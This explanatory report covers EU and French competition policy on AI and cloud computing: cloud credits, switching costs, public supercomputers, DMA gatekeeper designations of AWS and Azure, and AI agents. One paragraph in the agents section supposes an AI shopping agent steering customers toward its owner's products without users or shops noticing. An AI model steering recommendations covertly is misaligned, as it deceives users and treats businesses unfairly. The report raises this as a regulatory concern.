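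A start-up that accepts Amazon's extra credits has to adapt its software to Amazon's chips. This makes leaving Amazon harder but also reduces the start-up's dependence on CUDA. The credits can therefore weaken competition between cloud providers while strengthening it in chips.

### French and EU limits on credits and switching costs

In May 2024 France passed the SREN law, a wide-ranging law on digital services. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, it limits cloud credits to one year and forbids providers to make them conditional on exclusivity. The economy minister can fine a provider that breaks these rules. Google's two-year offer appears to exceed the time limit. But the law doesn't cap the amount of credits, so Google could offer the same $350,000 for use within a year.

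The SREN law also stops providers from charging more than their own costs when a customer transfers its data to another provider, and requires cloud services to work together better. These rules expire on 12 January 2027, when the EU Data Act fully replaces them. The Data Act, as adopted in 2023, requires providers to remove obstacles to switching and bans charges for switching from that date. Google, Amazon and Microsoft had already announced in early 2024 that they would not charge transfer fees to customers who left altogether.

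Abolishing these fees would make little difference to the start-up in the example. The smaller provider would still cost $370,000, or $20,000 more than staying, because most of the cost of moving comes from adapting software and rebuilding the model. Compatibility rules could reduce that work, but more slowly. The Data Act does not limit credits, so the French rule has no EU equivalent. The Autorité asked the DGCCRF, the French consumer protection and fraud authority, to watch credits for AI companies closely when it applies the SREN law. The Autorité also proposed that the Commission consider designating providers of model marketplaces as gatekeepers under the DMA.

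### Public supercomputers

Researchers can use public supercomputers free of charge if they contribute to open science, for example by publishing their results. A team from the French university CentraleSupélec used the Jean Zay supercomputer on these terms to train CroissantLLM, a bilingual model. The Autorité de la concurrence wanted more investment in public supercomputers across Europe. It also suggested letting companies use them for a fee, with priority for research, and setting criteria for how open the resulting models should be.

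The public supercomputer Jean Zay, which hundreds of research projects share, was due to receive 1,456 H100 GPUs in 2024. Meta had trained its Llama 3 models on two clusters of its own, each with about 24,000 GPUs. Public supercomputers are also unsuitable for running a commercial service, because users get access for only a few weeks or months. One respondent said that many French start-ups trained their models on a public machine and then turned to private providers, including Amazon, to serve customers.

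Europe has since invested much more. The JUPITER supercomputer in Germany, which opened in September 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, and the Commission announced plans that year for "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. Private clusters have grown too, and by 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI had one with about 200,000 GPUs. JUPITER is large enough to train a capable model, but it must serve many users and does not reduce dependence on Nvidia.

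### Cheaper training and open weights

The Autorité expected better techniques to reduce the need for computing power. One of these, "mixture of experts", divides a model into parts and uses only some of them for each answer. Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, for example, used 39 billion of its 141 billion weights at a time. Another technique, LoRA, reduces the computing power needed for fine-tuning. Because smaller models performed less well, the Autorité did not expect them to replace the largest ones soon.

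The strongest evidence for cheaper training came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model had used 2,048 Nvidia GPUs for just under two months. The run cost about $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The Autorité had cited an estimate of more than $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. The two figures are not directly comparable, and DeepSeek's excludes staff, earlier research and failed experiments. DeepSeek was also backed by a wealthy hedge fund and had access to a large stock of chips. Even so, its results showed that a developer could train a highly competitive model with far fewer chips than the largest American companies were using.

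DeepSeek published its model's weights, so other companies could run and adapt the model without paying to train it. The Autorité de la concurrence had recognised this benefit of open weights, but thought they did little for a company that wanted to train a new foundation model. Such a company would also need the training code and data, which developers usually keep secret. The Autorité also observed that commercial developers tended to keep their best models closed. DeepSeek was an important exception, and in August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, the larger of which could run on a single high-end GPU. A start-up building a legal or medical assistant can now often do without its own foundation model, but it still has to buy computing power to serve its users, often from one of the same cloud providers.

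The cost of competing at the top of the market has continued to rise. In February 2026, Amazon forecast capital spending of about $200 billion for the year and Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, much of it for AI. Respondents had told the Autorité that access to computing power would become less of a problem as competition in AI chips grew. That competition has grown, but mainly for very large customers. In October 2025, Anthropic agreed to use up to one million of Google's chips, and OpenAI agreed to buy enough AMD chips to draw six gigawatts of power. Both companies could afford to adapt their software to chips that do not run CUDA.

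## The Commission's consultation and the use of the Digital Markets Act for cloud and AI services

The French opinion focused on what developers need to build a model. The Commission's consultation also covered how developers then get their models onto phones, into office software and to business customers. It drew about 120 contributions on generative AI, most from companies and business associations.

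Kowalski and colleagues based their September 2024 policy brief on these responses, the June workshop, interviews and the Commission's market investigations. The brief is a good guide to how the staff were thinking, though it is not an official position.

### Data, staff and feedback

Respondents named much the same bottlenecks as in France, though the chip shortage was already easing. The wait for an Nvidia H100 had fallen from nearly 12 months at the end of 2023 to three or four months. Data looked like a more lasting problem. Large companies were paying publishers and news outlets for good content, at prices few start-ups could afford without a rich backer. Start-ups also struggled to match salaries at large American companies, although non-compete clauses did not seem to be widespread.

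Respondents were less sure whether a popular AI model would keep improving simply because it was popular. A search engine gets better with use because its operator learns which links people click. A foundation model can't be updated continuously with new data because retraining costs too much, but its developer can still learn from users' corrections and the documents they upload. If this effect is strong, the chatbot with the most users will give the best answers and attract still more users. Kowalski and colleagues thought this effect could become a barrier to new companies but left the question open.

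### Five risks

Kowalski and colleagues listed five risks to competition, all of which authorities could pursue under existing law. One is that a large company keeps an essential input to itself or reserves it for a partner. For example, a dominant developer might buy exclusive rights to the best collection of medical texts, so that nobody else could train a good medical model.

A company could also use its power over one product to win customers for another. If the owner of a popular search engine forced its users to take its AI model too, competing models would lose those users even if the competing models were better. Agreements between rivals are another concern, because two developers working together on a model might tell each other their planned prices.

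Margin squeeze, which is harder to spot, can arise when a company sells an input to a rival and also competes with that rival for customers. Suppose a cloud company charges a developer €7 for the computing power to answer 1,000 questions, and sells its own chatbot for €9 per 1,000. If the developer's other costs are €3, it needs €10 to break even and cannot match the €9 price without losing money. The cloud company may still make money, because the same computing power costs it only €4. EU courts ask, roughly, whether the dominant company's own chatbot business could make a profit if it also had to pay €7 for computing power. With these invented figures it would lose €1, so the prices would squeeze out even an equally efficient rival.

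The last risk is that large companies buy future competitors. A buyer may close down the start-up's product or abandon its own competing project, leaving customers with one fewer model in either case. Many such deals would fall below the EU turnover thresholds, as Microsoft's deal with Inflection did.

### Market shares and benefits

Authorities usually start with a company's share of sales when they assess its market power. This worked badly for AI models in 2024 because many earned little or no revenue. Kowalski and colleagues suggested four other kinds of measure, each with an obvious weakness.

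| Measure | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Users, interactions, or tokens (the units of data a model processes) | A few customers with very long documents can outweigh many ordinary users in tokens, but not in users |
| Cost and power of the computing used for inference | An inefficient model looks more important than an efficient one |
| Purchases and downloads, including models that others derive from an open one | People download models they never use |
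| Requests that other companies' software sends to the model | Leaves out people who use the developer's own app |

The largest developers now earn billions of dollars a year, so revenue has become more informative. But it still doesn't reflect the use of an open model that thousands of companies run for free.

An authority would also have to weigh the benefits of a partnership. It may combine skills that neither company has alone, spread technical knowledge, or make a scarce input cheaper. To justify a restrictive agreement under Article 101, the companies must show that customers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is necessary to achieve it, and that enough competition remains. A young developer could easily show that it needed a cloud company's chips, but it would be harder to show that it needed to promise to use no others.

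### Phones, WhatsApp and publishers' content

The most specific inquiry in the brief concerns Gemini Nano, a small Google model that runs on the phone. DG Competition was looking into whether Google's agreements with manufacturers such as Samsung made it harder for other developers to get their models onto the same phones. Such a model takes up memory, so a manufacturer has little reason to install two, and most people never change what comes with a phone. The Commission had relied on similar reasoning in 2018, when it fined Google more than €4 billion over practices that included making manufacturers pre-install its search app and browser on Android phones.

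The Commission has since opened formal antitrust cases on AI, including two in December 2025. One concerns Meta's exclusion of rival AI assistants from WhatsApp and led to the interim measures of June 2026. In the other, the Commission is examining whether Google uses publishers' articles and YouTube videos for its AI services on unfair terms. Publishers complain that they cannot refuse this use without risking their place in Google's search results.

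### How the Digital Markets Act applies to AI

An AI developer can become a gatekeeper under the DMA if its product fits one of the law's ten service categories. Generative AI is not a category, but search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing are. The DMA can also apply to AI when a gatekeeper adds it to a service the Commission has already designated. In January 2026, for example, the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give competing AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses.

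To be designated, a service must usually have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years. Its owner must also have an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion. A new chatbot could therefore have hundreds of millions of users for some time before it met these thresholds. The Commission can designate a smaller or newer service, but only after a market investigation.

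The Autorité's 2024 proposal to designate companies specifically for their model marketplaces would be useful because of how the DMA defines ranking. The DMA forbids gatekeepers to rank their own products above competitors', but its definition of ranking covers marketplaces, search engines, social networks, video platforms and virtual assistants, and leaves out cloud services. If the Commission designated a marketplace in its own right, its owner could not put its own model at the top of the list without good reason. It is less clear whether the same would be true if the Commission designated only the cloud service.

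### Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure

The Commission began with cloud services. On 18 November 2025, with help from the Dutch competition authority, it opened investigations into whether Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Azure should be designated as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). It opened a third investigation into whether the DMA's obligations suit cloud computing.

On 25 June 2026 the Commission told Amazon and Microsoft its preliminary position that their cloud services, AWS and Azure, should come under the Digital Markets Act, although neither met the Act's numerical thresholds. Those thresholds suit cloud services poorly, because people who use an app on AWS's servers usually have no dealings with AWS. According to the Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), AWS and Azure were the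 largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU and had led the market for years. Amazon and Microsoft appeared to have invested far more than their competitors, and their customers faced high costs to leave.

The Commission's grounds also included AI. It found that the two companies' AI tools and partnerships had become a "decisive factor" when customers chose a cloud provider, and that AWS and Azure seemed to keep much of the new demand that AI created. Under the DMA, the Commission could count Microsoft's AI partnerships as evidence of Azure's strength without showing that Microsoft controlled its partners, as merger control would have required. It had earlier concluded that Microsoft did not have lasting control of OpenAI.

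Foo reports in *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules* that both companies objected. Amazon said that the Commission had disregarded the range of cloud services available to Europeans, and that the DMA would add a heavy layer of rules to the Data Act. The two laws partly overlap, since both help customers move their data. But the DMA also stops a gatekeeper from using its business customers' private data to compete with them, which matters to a developer that runs its model on Azure while Microsoft sells a rival one.

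Microsoft complained that the Commission was ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud and Gemini. Microsoft has a point about AI, because Google is present along the entire supply chain. But the Commission was assessing cloud services, and Google's was smaller than the other two. The Commission could still investigate Google Cloud later.

The Commission confirmed its findings on 8 December 2026 and designated Amazon and Microsoft as its first gatekeepers for cloud services. Novinky.cz's *Brusel označil nové gatekeepery. Amazon a Microsoft čekají přísnější pravidla* reports that they have six months to comply, which gives them until June 2027. They can challenge the decision in the EU courts, but an appeal does not automatically suspend the obligations.

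Foo said the consequences of designation include limits on self-preferencing (favouring one's own products) and requirements on interoperability and data portability. It is uncertain how much will change in practice. The DMA's main interoperability obligation refers to operating systems and virtual assistants, and the law has no provision on cloud credits. The third investigation is therefore at least as important as the designations, since it could lead the Commission to update the obligations for cloud services. The Commission has 18 months for this investigation under the DMA, until about May 2027.

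It is also unclear how far the designations extend to AI services. When the European Commission announced its preliminary findings, it treated AI as a reason to designate the two cloud services but did not specify which AI products the obligations would cover. If Bedrock, which gives AWS customers access to models from several developers, counts as part of AWS, the obligations would apply to it too. They would not apply to ChatGPT just because OpenAI rents computing power from Azure.

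### AI agents

The Autorité de la concurrence had meanwhile moved on to the products people use. Its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) is about AI agents, which can plan and carry out a series of tasks with some autonomy. A company needs a generative model, good data and enough computing power for inference to offer one. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market in May 2026.

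That is a high share for three companies, but it does not show that any one of them is dominant. Their ranking would also depend on the measure. Counting users favours a company with a popular free chatbot, while revenue favours one like Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic were start-ups that overtook much larger companies, which suggests that the market was open to newcomers, but to do so they needed billions of dollars and a great deal of computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

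The Autorité de la concurrence found that some agents were becoming platforms where people can get information and use other companies' services without leaving the agent. It paid particular attention to shopping. Agents that handle all or part of a purchase were not yet available in France, but chatbots were already recommending products. The Autorité tested two chatbots to see how they recommended products and cited their sources.

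An online shop depends on an agent's recommendations much as it depends on its search ranking, but it may find unfair treatment by an agent harder to prove. A search engine shows a page of links, so a shop can see that it has dropped from third place to thirtieth. An agent may name only two or three products, and its answer can change with the wording of the question. If the agent's owner also sells products or takes a commission, it has a reason to steer customers, possibly without the customer or the shop noticing.

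### How early to intervene

Some critics think AI markets are too young for rules like the DMA's. Geoffrey Manne and Dirk Auer of the International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, argued in 2024 that authorities had overrated the advantage of owning a lot of data. Google and Meta had far more data than OpenAI, yet OpenAI produced the first mass-market chatbot. On this view, an authority that steps in early may protect the wrong companies or forbid a partnership that would have created a new competitor.

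Early rules can also delay products. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its new AI features in the EU because of the DMA's interoperability requirements, and most European iPhone users had to wait until spring 2025 to get them. Apple had an interest in blaming the law, and the Commission did not accept that the DMA required a delay. But the example shows that a gatekeeper can respond to an obligation by offering fewer features.

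The opposing argument is that a market may "tip", meaning that the leader's advantages reinforce one another until nobody can catch up, and that a fine then does little good. The Commission opened the *Google Shopping* case in 2010 and fined Google in 2017, and the Court of Justice upheld the decision only in 2024. Many of the price-comparison services that complained had lost most of their traffic long before that. In July 2024 the Commission and the British and American authorities undertook in a joint statement on AI to deal with risks before the harm became entrenched or irreversible. The Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the G7 authorities discussed the supply of key inputs into AI in Paris on 4 December 2026.

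The case for acting now on cloud services is strong. AWS has sold cloud computing since 2006, so the market is not new, and the Commission's evidence of lock-in goes back years. In *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate monopolies, welcomed the preliminary findings and accused Amazon and Microsoft of locking in customers and shutting out competitors. Even Amazon's main objections were about overlapping rules and lost investment, not the age of the market.

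The case is weaker for models and agents. Their makers still overtake one another often, and switching models usually takes a business much less work than leaving a cloud provider. This may change as agents store more of a customer's history and connect to more of its software. If a company does not yet have an entrenched position but foreseeably will soon, the DMA allows the Commission to designate it and apply only some of the obligations, such as data portability. For an AI agent, this would do less harm than imposing the full list if the market stayed competitive.
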